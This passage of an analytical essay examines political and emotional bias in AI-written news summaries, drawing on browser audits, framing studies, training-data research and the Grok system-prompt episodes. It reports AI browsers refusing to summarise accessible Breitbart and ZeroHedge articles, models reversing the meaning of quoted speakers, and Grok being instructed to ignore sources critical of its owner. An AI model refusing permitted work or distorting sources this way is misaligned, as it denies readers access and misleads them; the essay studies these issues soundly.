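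Another difficulty is that the judge, GPT-5.2, had instructions to ignore viewpoints that a text "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes". An article that argues for lower taxes should therefore count as right-leaning, while a summary that begins "The author argues for lower taxes" should count as neutral, even if it repeats every argument. Xia and colleagues recognised the general problem when they measured writing quality, and left out the use of sources because summaries routinely attribute their claims to the article. This attribution presumably lowers the slant scores too. It helps readers see whose opinion they are reading, but the arguments may be as one-sided as in the article.

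The choice of outlets limits the comparison between left and right. The team had planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but dropped both because the browsers consistently refused to summarise their articles, even though the articles were accessible. Comet, for example, cited the user's or the organisation's settings. The cause is unclear, but could be a rule about unreliable sites or a technical restriction. Refusing to summarise an article affects a reader's access to it more than softening its slant does, but the averages don't include refusals. The remaining outlets were also unevenly matched. The Guardian, CNN and NBC News scored −3.6 on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, just past the cut-off of −3.5 for the left, while Fox News and One America News Network scored about 8 on the right.

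An average over all political news can also hide opposite biases on particular subjects, so it is of little use to a newsroom that mostly covers one of them. In coverage of gender and diversity policy, 14% of neutral articles received left-leaning summaries and 3% received right-leaning ones. On immigration, browsers toned down 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones. But on Israel and the Middle East, they toned down 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones.

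### Anger, fear and urgency

The browsers' summaries toned down emotion more than politics. They reduced anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and added it to 2.3% of the others. They reduced fear in 21.2% of fearful articles and added it to 11.7% of articles without it. According to a separate program that detects negative language, 34.8% of negative articles received neutral summaries, while 8.8% of neutral articles received negative ones. Edge again changed the most, reducing anger in 73% of angry articles, compared with 53% for Chrome and 42% for Comet.

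The summaries partly offset human editors' preference for bad news by using calmer language. The program classed 49% of the articles as negative but only 35% to 38% of the summaries, depending on the browser. However, the summaries still cover the events that editors chose, so a reader gets a calmer account of a murder rather than a report on a falling crime rate.

Summaries sometimes became more alarming because condensing removed the context that had made an article reassuring. One article began by reporting that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started. The summaries put the events in chronological order, so they opened with the outbreak. An MSNBC article devoted 20 paragraphs to the Trump administration's idea of sending citizens "dividend" cheques from government savings, and quoted both sides. The summaries opened with the conclusion that the cheques would almost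 certainly never come. Neither change introduced a false statement, so an accuracy check would miss both. For stories on immigration, the Middle East and crime, browsers added fear to calm articles at a slightly higher rate than they reduced it in fearful ones, though the differences were well within chance.

A lower anger score isn't necessarily an improvement, because the measure doesn't distinguish a writer's anger from that of people in the story. In the Norbridge article, the quotation about the hospital cleaner who must choose between the bus and lunch is part of what happened at the council meeting. A summary that drops it would probably score as calmer, but its readers would not learn how strongly people objected. Tone can also indicate how urgent a story is. If a reporter describes a failing dam in alarmed language, a calm summary of the same engineering facts may not convey that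 urgency.

Xia and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and add that some scholars think openly evaluative language makes a journalist's own perspective easier to see. A reader of an angry column knows that the writer has taken a side and can allow for it. If a summary keeps the column's selection of facts but loses its tone, the reader has less warning. By Xia and colleagues' measure, about 7% of the articles consisted mainly of opinion or personal anecdote. The summaries were clearer than the articles and almost free of clickbait, but 78% of the most engaging articles became less engaging when summarized.

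Other researchers have treated the same softening as an error. Liu, Feng and colleagues found in *P3Sum* (2024) that the summarisers of the time changed an article's political stance in more than half of their summaries. They considered this a misrepresentation of the author and built a system to keep the stance. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) presented a method for preserving the morally charged words that journalists choose deliberately. Panels of experts and ordinary readers judged that it kept more of an article's moral framing without making the summary worse overall.

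Whether a summary should soften its source depends on what the reader asked for. Someone who asks for a summary of a column wants to know what the columnist thinks, so the summary should report that opinion at full strength and attribute it. But a reader who wants to know what happened at the council is better off without the reporter's irritation. The browsers used one standard summary function for both kinds of request.

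### An earlier finding of a pro-Democratic lean

Studies of older models reached a less reassuring conclusion. In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) collected 20,344 articles through Google News on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. They had Google's early model PaLM 2 and small versions of LLaMA, Mistral and Vicuna each write three summaries of every article: one favouring Democrats, one favouring Republicans and one with no political instruction.

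To see which side the default summary resembled, the researchers trained one program to tell default summaries from pro-Democratic ones and another to tell them from pro-Republican ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a program does better the more the two kinds of text differ. Their polarisation index is the difference between the two accuracies:

> P = accuracy(Democratic vs default) − accuracy(Republican vs default)

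In one analysis, default summaries were told apart from pro-Democratic ones with an average accuracy of 55.45% and from pro-Republican ones with 57.99%, so the index P was −2.54 percentage points. A negative value means the default summaries were harder to tell from the pro-Democratic ones. Averaged over the five subjects, P was −4.86 for LLaMA, −3.95 for PaLM 2, −2.46 for Mistral and −0.04 for Vicuna. The largest lean was PaLM 2's on guns, at −9.49, while Vicuna leaned slightly towards Republicans on that subject.

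In a shorter version of the study, Vijay and colleagues print an example of what the lean could look like. The source article reported hoax calls about shootings at schools in New Mexico, but the default summary called for stricter gun laws in nearly the same words as the pro-Democratic summary. An editor would have cut the appeal for legislation because the article was about false alarms.

The index is weaker evidence than the example. Both accuracies were close to 50%, so even the summaries with opposite instructions were hard to tell from the default. The index also depends on how well a model imitates each party. If the model exaggerates the Republican version, even a balanced default summary will resemble the Democratic version more closely. And because the researchers never scored the articles, a default summary could lean Democratic because it accurately reflects an article that does.

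Browser summaries in 2026 show no such consistent lean. Guns had the strongest pro-Democratic lean in 2024, but was among the subjects where the browsers shifted texts furthest to the right relative to the articles. Newer models still lean when they have no article to follow, however. *Fair or Framed?* (2025) analysed 10,850 news articles that seven models wrote from sets of political statements. The articles mostly leaned left, and neutral ones were rare even when the statements were evenly balanced. The models also reversed the meaning of about a third of the quotations, despite instructions not to distort them. A source article seems to limit a model's own slant, so a newsroom can't assume from summarising results that a model will write stories without one.

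### The pull towards the centre

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) found a different tendency in *Left, Right, or Center?*. They asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, to label 12,000 articles as left, centre or right, and most of the models chose "centre" too often. The articles already had labels from AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias. Claude did best, matching the AllSides label 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

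The models then summarised another 1,000 articles under four instructions: to be faithful to the article, or to write from the left, the centre or the right. Gemini 3 Pro, another of the nine models, judged the slant of the summaries. The table gives the share that had the requested slant or, when the instruction was to be faithful, the same label as the article.

| Model | Faithful | Left | Centre | Right |
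|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44% | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 41% | 12% | 89% | 7% |

Nearly every model could write from the centre when asked, but fewer could write convincingly from the right than from the left. When a summary missed its target, Gemini usually labelled it "centre" rather than the opposite side. This supports the suspicion about Vijay and colleagues' polarisation index, since models that write less convincingly from a Republican perspective would seem to lean Democratic.

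Errors by Gemini, the judge, may account for much of the loss in faithful summaries' scores, so the low scores don't prove that summarising removes an article's slant. Gemini also chose "centre" too often when it labelled full articles. Its published agreement statistic implies that it matched AllSides on about 47% of them, so a summary that kept its article's slant perfectly might have scored little more than 47%. Compared with that figure, the leading models' summaries lost only a few points. The same weakness could affect any audit in which a model decides what counts as neutral.

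Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious and that Grok is an exception because its developer, xAI, tries to avoid unnecessary refusals. This is plausible, but the experiment compared finished products that differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of safety training. Grok also stood out only when told to take a side. Its score for faithful summaries was less than two points above GPT-5's and Claude's, a gap that could be due to chance with 1,000 articles. An editor who wants summaries to preserve a column's political slant wouldn't gain much by switching to Grok.

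### Whether the centre is neutral

Xia and colleagues used a scale that gives a score of zero both to texts at the political centre and to texts with no bias. The two differ, because the centre is a position between the parties of one country at one time. Vijay and colleagues found universal healthcare among the themes that marked a summary as pro-Democratic, yet in Britain the main parties all support a public health service. A summariser that adjusted a British report on hospitals towards the American centre would slant it. The centre also moves when a party changes its policies, even if the facts of a story stay the same.

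Moving to the midpoint can also make a summary less accurate. The judge was instructed to count a text as negative towards a party if it critically highlighted the party's failures. An article about a governor convicted of taking bribes would probably qualify, and a neutral summary of it would have to weaken the main fact. The same applies to a dispute in which the evidence mostly supports one side. Nearly everyone at the Norbridge meeting opposed the fare increase, so "The plan drew mixed reactions" is centrist but misleading.

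A neutrally worded text can still be slanted by what it leaves out. *All Things Considered* (2023) compared articles from different outlets on the same story and found that including or omitting certain events revealed an outlet's politics, even at mainstream outlets with strong norms of objectivity. A model summarizing an article has to omit most of it, so it makes many such choices. GPT-5.2 scored the framing and tone of each summary separately from the article and never compared the two for missing facts. The accuracy check wouldn't find missing facts either, because it tested only the sentences in the summary.

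*What Stays and What Goes* (Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi, 2026) examines how summarising affects the partisanship of news. According to Xia and colleagues, it tested chatbots under controlled conditions and found that summarising reduced ideological bias, but that summaries differed between liberal and conservative outlets. Hosseinmardi's project page, *LLM-Mediated Information Systems*, describes the wider worry that models favour some framings and omit others when they condense political news. The agreement on reduced bias is useful because the two studies used different set-ups. The difference between outlets could mean that the chatbots treated the two sides unequally, or that liberal and conservative articles lose different things when anyone shortens them.

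There are still practical reasons to move summaries towards the political centre. A company whose browser serves readers of every party can't choose one side as its default, and a mild pull towards the middle does less harm than an unnoticed pull towards one party. Many readers also want a rest from partisan language. For a single article, though, the company can get most of this benefit by attributing the claim to its source. For example, "In an opinion piece for Fox News, the author argues that the tax should go" keeps the claim at full strength and shows where it came from, without the browser endorsing it.

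A model summarizing an event, rather than a single article, can draw on several accounts. Lee, Bang and colleagues, in *NeuS* (2022), proposed making neutral summaries from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same story. Readers could learn from such a summary which facts each side had left out, which they couldn't learn from a toned-down version of one article. The model would still decide how much of each account to keep. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, in *When Bigger Isn’t Better* (2026), tested summaries of several news articles and found that using a bigger model doesn't guarantee a fair mixture.

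## Framing and emphasis in model summaries compared with human-written ones

The browser audit compared summaries with their source articles, while *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared model summaries with summaries by BBC journalists. The second comparison is closer to the choice facing a newsroom that might replace its digest editor with a model. The more capable models often framed the news more than the journalists did.

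### One-sentence summaries of BBC articles

The articles come from XSum, a widely used collection of BBC stories, each with a one-sentence summary written by a person. Reducing an article to one sentence forces the writer to pick one main point, so framing should be easy to find. Pastorino and Moosavi took 15,499 summaries by 27 models, about 570 per model, from two earlier studies. The models range from small systems such as BART and T5 to GPT-4, Claude and Llama, and all date from 2024 or earlier.

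A summary counted as framed if it presented the story through a recognisable interpretation, for example by assigning blame, using evaluative words or selectively leaving out information. In one example, the BBC wrote that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model wrote that the country had been "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both sentences fit the facts and would pass an accuracy check, but the model's adds a judgement about how serious the matter is.

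Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nano) each labelled every summary "framed" or "not framed", and the majority label was used. An expert in linguistics and framing analysis then labelled 320 of the model-written summaries, consulting a second expert about uncertain cases. The majority labels agreed fairly well with the expert labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.62), about as well as the journalists who judged pairs of New York Times articles agreed with each other. But the expert labels mostly reflect one person's idea of framing, and Pastorino and Moosavi don't report how often a second expert working independently would have agreed.

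### Correcting for the jury's mistakes

The experts confirmed 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels. They also considered 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had labelled "not framed" to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures to correct the jury's results. Each summary with a "framed" label counts as 0.778, each of the others counts as 0.163, and the average is the calibrated framing rate. If the jury labels 60% of a model's summaries "framed", the calculation is

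> 0.60 × 0.778 + 0.40 × 0.163 ≈ 0.53

which gives a calibrated rate of 53%. Whatever the jury decides, the rate can't fall below 16.3% or rise above 77.8%.

This method tends to make writers look more alike than they are, because the share of "framed" labels that are correct depends on how common framing is. The published agreement figures imply that the jury labelled a little under half of the 320 summaries "framed". If we round that to half, the jury caught about 83% of the summaries the experts considered framed and wrongly flagged about 21% of the rest.

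A cautious journalist might frame 20 of every 100 summaries. With the same error rates, the jury would flag about 17 of those 20 and 17 of the other 80. The calibrated rate would be 37%, nearly twice the true rate. For a writer who frames 80 of every 100, the calibrated rate would be about 60%, so a true difference of 60 percentage points would shrink to about 23.

So the real gap between models and journalists could be larger than the published one, if the jury makes the same mistakes on both kinds of writing. Nobody has checked this, because all 320 expert labels were for model-written text. The jury might detect models' stock phrases but miss subtler framing by journalists, which would make the models look worse than they are. Or the OpenAI jury might favour phrasing like its own, which is also a risk in the browser audit, and make some of the models look better than they are. Expert labels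 for a few hundred of the BBC's own sentences would settle much of this.

### Higher rates in the larger models

The journalists' calibrated framing rate was about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded these rates, and nearly all of them did in politics. The excess in health news is more surprising, since journalists frame least there. For example, if a new drug reduced asthma attacks by a fifth in a trial of 40 patients, a summary saying it "offers hope to asthma sufferers" would contain no false statement, but the numbers would be more useful to readers.

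The smallest models often had lower framing rates than the journalists. Pastorino and Moosavi attribute this partly to bad writing, because a garbled summary may not have enough structure to express an interpretation. A low framing rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model summarizes well.

Model size doesn't fully explain the high rates either. Within families of related models, the larger versions framed slightly less than the smaller ones. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower set of examples, had a clearer effect. Models fine-tuned on XSum's human-written summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval) than the same models without fine-tuning. A newsroom could apply this by fine-tuning a model on its own past digests.

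Length may account for some of the difference, because a longer text has more room for interpretation. Texts labelled "framed" averaged 147 words, compared with 83 for the others, while the BBC's sentence about the South African meat has only 19. Pastorino and Moosavi point out that the correlation between length and framing is weak, at 0.19, so length can't be the whole explanation. However, they did not compare models with journalists at equal length, and an editor would normally hold both to the same limit.

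### Calmer than the article, more framed than the journalist

These results and the browser audit by Xia and colleagues can both be correct, although they seem to conflict. The audit found that summaries often toned down slanted articles and seldom added slant to neutral ones, but it compared the summaries with the original articles, whereas these results compare them with human-written summaries. Suppose an article contains ten loaded phrases, a model's summary keeps three of them and a journalist's summary keeps one. Someone who reads the model's summary then gets less interpretation than they would from the article, but more than they would from the journalist's summary.

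The two studies also measured different things. A model can remove a columnist's partisan language and still add dramatic language. For example, calling mislabelled meat a "growing scandal" is a frame, but it favours neither Democrats nor Republicans, so a judge of political slant would have no reason to score it as left or right.

Other differences include two years of model development and the hidden instructions in the browsers. Pastorino and Moosavi labelled only the summaries, so their results can't show whether the frames came from the models or the articles. Researchers could answer both questions in one experiment by having the same judge label each article, its human summary and its model summary. The judge should also record which frames each text contains, because a model might replace one of the journalist's frames with another without changing the overall rate.

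### The loss of moral wording

Liscio and colleagues studied one kind of framing that summaries can lose, the choice of morally charged words. In one example, a 2002 Kyodo News article directly quoted campaign groups condemning a US plan on climate change. A summary saying that the groups "criticized" the plan would be accurate but would not convey how angry they were.

The researchers used a collection of 400 news articles in which people had marked every word for an event or action that carried a moral judgement, about 24 words per article. Three models, Llama 3 70B, Command R+ and DeepSeek R1, summarised 60 of the articles in up to 200 words under five sets of instructions.

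| Instruction to the model | Moral words kept per summary (range across the three models) |
|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 5.0–5.9 |
| Preserve the article's moral framing | 5.7–6.5 |
| First list the moral words, then keep them | 6.4–8.0 |
| Keep the words that a specially trained program has listed | 8.2–8.8 |
| Keep the words that people have marked | 9.4–10.2 |

Ordinary summaries kept roughly a quarter of the moral words. Some loss is unavoidable when an article of about 25 sentences is cut to 200 words, and without human summaries of the same articles we can't tell whether an editor would have kept more. The table shows that asking for moral framing in general terms achieved little. One reason is that the models were poor at finding the words people had marked. Their lists had F1 scores of 22% to 24%, compared with 47% for the trained program.

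Paid volunteers highlighted the passages of each article that they considered morally framed, then rated how well Llama's summaries preserved them on a five-point scale. Supplying the model with the human list increased the number of moral words by about 70% but raised the average rating only from 3.15 to 3.33. Keeping a word is evidently not enough to keep the judgement it expressed. Liscio and colleagues also found that these instructions risked adding moral language to neutral parts of a story.

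For a digest, direct quotation is often the safest way to keep such language, provided the model quotes correctly.

### Quotations with the meaning reversed

The reversed quotations in *Fair or Framed?* show that models can't always be relied on to do so. Each model wrote its articles from ten statements by invented interviewees on a subject such as immigration. Between one and nine of the statements were left-wing, and the rest were right-wing. Each model was told that it was a journalist who could take any position but had to include quotations. For all seven models, 33% to 38% of quotations gave the speaker the opposite political position. In Norbridge, this would be like quoting the hospital cleaner in support of the fare increase.

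For GPT-4o, 52% of the reversals turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one, so its errors went almost equally both ways. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 67%, a clear political bias. This model also wrote left-leaning articles from mostly right-wing statements more often than it wrote right-leaning articles from mostly left-wing ones, by 25 percentage points.

All seven models reversed more quotations when interviewees stated their views openly than when they only implied them. This is odd, because an open statement should be easier to quote correctly. Larger models did no better, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 reversed quotations in much the same way as the 32-billion-parameter version.

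GPT-4o scored all the articles, including its own. It agreed almost perfectly with two people on 150 test articles, but those articles were all about immigration and came from a single model. The instructions also made neutrality optional, which most newsrooms would not do. GPT-3.5 had written the statements by turning short political claims into first-person interviews. The study had no human reporters working from the same statements, though an editor would presumably stop using a reporter who reversed one in three quotations.

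The rate should be lower when a model summarises a finished article, because the article contains the quotation and usually explains what the speaker meant. But crediting a statement to the wrong person was the most common mistake in the browser summaries. A newsroom that uses a model to shorten articles should therefore compare every name and quotation with the original, even if it checks little else.

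### Changes in tone

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that, averaged over six models, summaries changed the source's tone in 26.42% of cases and relied too heavily on its opening in 10.12%.

These averages cover 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon product reviews. For the interviews alone, the averages are about 30% and 8%. The figures for the first four models in the table come from *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the first version of the study. Alessa and colleagues added the last two models after a peer reviewer asked for them.

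| Model | News interviews with changed tone | News interviews with overweighted opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 26.2% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.9% | 17.6% |

The two newest models, both from 2025, changed the most. All six are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these percentages are weak evidence about current products.

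GPT-4o mini labelled the tone of each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral, and any difference between the two counted as a change. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries, 13.1% of the interviews moved towards neutral and 11.5% moved away from it. The other three models in the first version also moved somewhat more interviews towards neutral than away. Fewer than 1% of interviews switched between positive and negative with each model. Much of the change therefore looks like random variation, with a slight shift towards neutral. A publisher might tolerate that across a large collection of summaries, but it would still matter to a person whose interview was given the wrong tone.

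Some of the changes may not be real. When the researchers tested GPT-4o mini on 500 product reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. Suppose it mislabels 8% of sources and, independently, 8% of summaries. It would then report a change whenever exactly one of the two labels was wrong:

> 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15

If the judge's errors were independent, about 15% of perfectly faithful summaries would appear to have changed the tone. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Llama models scored between 14.5% and 16% on the product reviews. Their true rates are unlikely to be zero, because the errors are probably not independent. When the judge misclassifies a review, it will often misclassify the summary in the same way, so no change appears. Still, the judge's mistakes could account for a good part of these scores. The accuracy test didn't include any interviews, so the size of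 the error in the news results is unknown.

### Reliance on the opening

To measure emphasis, Alessa and colleagues divided each source into three equal parts and used software to score how similar the summary was in meaning to each part, with 1 as the maximum. They counted a summary as overweighting the opening if its score for the first part was more than 0.05 higher than its score for the middle. They acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary, and the measure ignores the last part. The average differences were small. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries of interviews, for example, scored 0.840 for the opening and 0.823 for the middle. But the difference was consistent enough to be statistically significant for every model for which the researchers reported a test.

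Alessa and colleagues consider any such preference a fault because they hold that every part of an interview is equally valid. The academic who oversaw the peer review disagreed, writing that if this were true, "there would be no point in summarization". The objection is even stronger for news articles, because reporters usually put the most important facts first. The Norbridge editor, with room for two sentences, would also rely mostly on the top of the story.

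Favoring the opening of a text does more harm when the text later changes direction. One of the product reviews begins by calling a Samsung tablet fun and useful, and ends with the customer returning it. News stories can also change direction, for instance when an accused person's denial comes in the last paragraph. A fairer test would use articles whose later paragraphs change the meaning of the opening, and measure how often editors and models include that change in their summaries.

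When a peer reviewer asked for a comparison with human summarisers, Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study could not show whether the models were better or worse than people. They replied that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers aren't feasible, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable. That is reasonable for millions of product reviews, but a news site that already pays someone to write an eight-item digest has a human alternative.

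The researchers also tried 18 ways to reduce the problems, and none worked for every model. Telling Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summariser, and not to omit anything or alter the tone, reduced tone changes in the interviews only from 21.9% to 21.0%. Making it less likely to choose negative words cut tone changes in the product reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, but raised the share of summaries that overweighted the opening from 7.0% to 18.4%, which an operator testing only for tone would have missed.

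### The purchase experiment

To test whether a change in tone affects decisions, Alessa and colleagues showed 70 people either original product reviews or model-written summaries. They selected summaries in which the model had made a neutral or negative review positive. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, participants chose between two manufacturers' versions of products such as kettles and video doorbells.

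People who read the positive summary chose the product about 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original review. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more. The published abstract gives the first result as a 32% higher likelihood of buying, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

This is a large effect, but it applies only to summaries with that particular error. In the first version of the study, each of the four models turned about 4% of the product reviews from neutral or negative to positive. If the other 96% had no effect on purchases, the average effect over all summaries would be

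> 0.04 × 32 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

The true average could even be negative, because those models more often made a positive review neutral, which they did to between 6% and 21% of all the reviews. UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, attributes the increase in purchases to a positive framing that models introduce. That describes the summaries in the experiment, but when these four models changed a review's framing, they usually did not make it more positive.

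The result also may not apply to news. A shopper reads a review to make a choice and has little other information about the product, while someone reading about a council vote may already have an opinion and often has nothing to decide. The experiment does show that an error in tone can matter even when every fact about the product is correct.

### Comparing whole digests

All of these experiments examine one text at a time, as do comparisons between complete articles. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News*, Trhlík and Stenetorp had nine models write 56,700 articles from the descriptions of 2,100 human-written ones, or 27 for each original. The collection is large enough to compare the political bias of human and model writing. But the descriptions determined each article's topic, and nobody had to decide which articles came first.

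The choice and order of items in a digest also contribute to framing. The Norbridge fare increase will seem more reasonable after an item about rising fuel prices than after one about a pay rise for councillors, even if the wording of its two-sentence summary stays the same. A model could match the editor on every individual summary and still produce a digest that gives a different impression of the city.

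A direct test would give several editors and several models the same sixty candidate stories, the same eight places to fill and the same word limit. Each model would need many runs to separate bias from noise. Readers who didn't know who had written each digest could then judge its selection, order and wording. The test would need more than one editor because the European broadcasters' panel disagreed so widely about what was newsworthy that a model might differ from one editor no more than two editors differ from each other. It should also run for several weeks, because a day dominated by one big story leaves little room for preferences to show.

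## Why model biases are shared and how that changes their total effect

If the Norbridge editor overplays crime, it affects only one site's readers, and the editor in the next town may underplay it. The same bias in a language model affects every digest it writes, in every town. Other companies' models may share the bias, because developers train them in similar ways on similar text.

### The politics of training text

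Most companies keep their training text secret, so *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) studies OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models whose training text is public. It samples more than 140,000 documents from each of six collections and uses two other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

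About 5% of the documents in the main training collections had a political lean. Each of these collections had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the two smaller collections used to turn OLMo into a chatbot, the ratios were 4.5 and 6.3 to one. The true imbalance may be larger, because in tests the labelling missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones.

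The three models' collections of training text hardly overlap, yet they took similar positions on eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration. The models' positions correlated with those in the text at 0.88. Eight issues is a small sample, and nobody retrained a model on balanced text to confirm the cause. Still, a company that gathers its own text from the web will probably end up with a model that leans much as its competitors' models do. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites many studies in which most leading models leaned left on polarised topics. Those studies mostly tested opinions, though, and the browser summaries showed no consistent left lean when the model had an article to follow.

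### Government news in the training text

Experiments have found evidence that news in the training text can change a model's answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages that matched any of 530,694 articles Chinese newspapers had printed from government scripts, or about 200,000 more from an official news app. They found matches in 1.64% of its Chinese documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

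The researchers then further trained Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 articles called it a democratic country. Training on other state-controlled news about the same subjects had a weaker effect.

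Commercial models show a similar pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, nine research assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, GPT and Claude models tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language if its press was less free. Waight and colleagues found that the main patterns held in the newest models available when they published in 2026. Each result could have another explanation, since ordinary writers may also describe their own country more favourably, but together they are strong evidence that governments influence models they don't regulate.

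Publishers that block AI crawlers may be increasing this influence. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) traced state-funded and state-run media in English web crawls. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of these media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025 (33% and 82% under an older classification of the outlets). The last sharp rise occurred mainly because independent public broadcasters opted out of the crawls. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of all crawled English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur. In a separate test on territorial disputes, retrieving a country's state media moved models' answers towards that country's claims, so governments can also affect answers through search.

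A developer can filter state propaganda out of a model's training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this with Russian state propaganda, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses other views on some subjects. Filtering weakens one government's influence on the model, but it also means the developer decides which political texts the model learns from.

### Human feedback

Human feedback may not correct the lean of the training text. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that publicly available scoring models, which learn to predict human raters' marks, scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones, and that the larger models leaned further left.

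The raters may not be the main cause. A scoring model usually starts as an ordinary language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces its value biases to that language model's training. Ceron and colleagues likewise found that most models already had their political positions before the later stages of training. A more balanced panel of raters is therefore unlikely to remove the lean by itself.

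### Grok and its owner

An operator's standing instructions can change a model's answers much faster than new training can. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that in 2025 the Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different instructions xAI had used over time. Under the May instructions, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June Musk objected to an answer that called right-wing violence deadlier, and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had told Grok to be "politically incorrect", and Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

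xAI's control was imprecise. By 11 July Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions but left on about a third, mostly those on social issues, according to a New York Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). After receiving the "politically incorrect" instruction, Grok also praised Hitler, and xAI temporarily withdrew it.

In February 2025, Grok was also instructed to ignore any source that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had acted without permission. Users had found the instruction because xAI makes its instructions public, and the company removed it.

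An owner can also influence a model without giving it instructions. In July 2025, AFP confirmed in a report carried by SpaceDaily that Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering whether people should colonise Mars. Its published instructions did not include this step. According to The Decoder, the model probably did this because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI.

Grok still leaned Republican before the 2026 midterms. In a study of nearly 500 races, it recommended the Republican in 92%, while GPT leaned the other way, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so the pages it retrieved probably account for much of the lean. The researchers also found hidden instructions added to some of the requests.

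### Models from different countries and companies

Grok is one product with an unusually outspoken owner. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in January 2026) compared 19 models from companies in the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. This avoids asking a model for its opinion directly, which often produces evasive or inconsistent answers.

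American models working in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models working in Chinese were more favourable to Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and sustainability, and Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were closer to Grok than to Gemini, though this was in 2024, before the changes the New York Times tested.

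The title slightly overstates the evidence, because Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes. A Chinese company's model might favour Chinese leaders because the company chose that position, or because it trained the model on a lot of the kind of Chinese text that Waight and colleagues found. The models also rated their own descriptions, so differences in how they rate could be mistaken for differences in what they write.

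Buyl and colleagues don't consider these differences a fault. They think there is no neutral position from which to measure a model's ideology, and that governments could abuse laws requiring neutrality. They would rather have companies disclose their design choices and regulators prevent a few models from dominating.

### Compared with a newspaper owner

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that owners had no clear effect on slant in the American newspapers they studied. A newspaper owner has to work through editors and reporters, who can argue, resign or tell a rival paper. At xAI, one employee added a sentence to Grok's system prompt that changed which sources it could use, and the change applied to every user at once.

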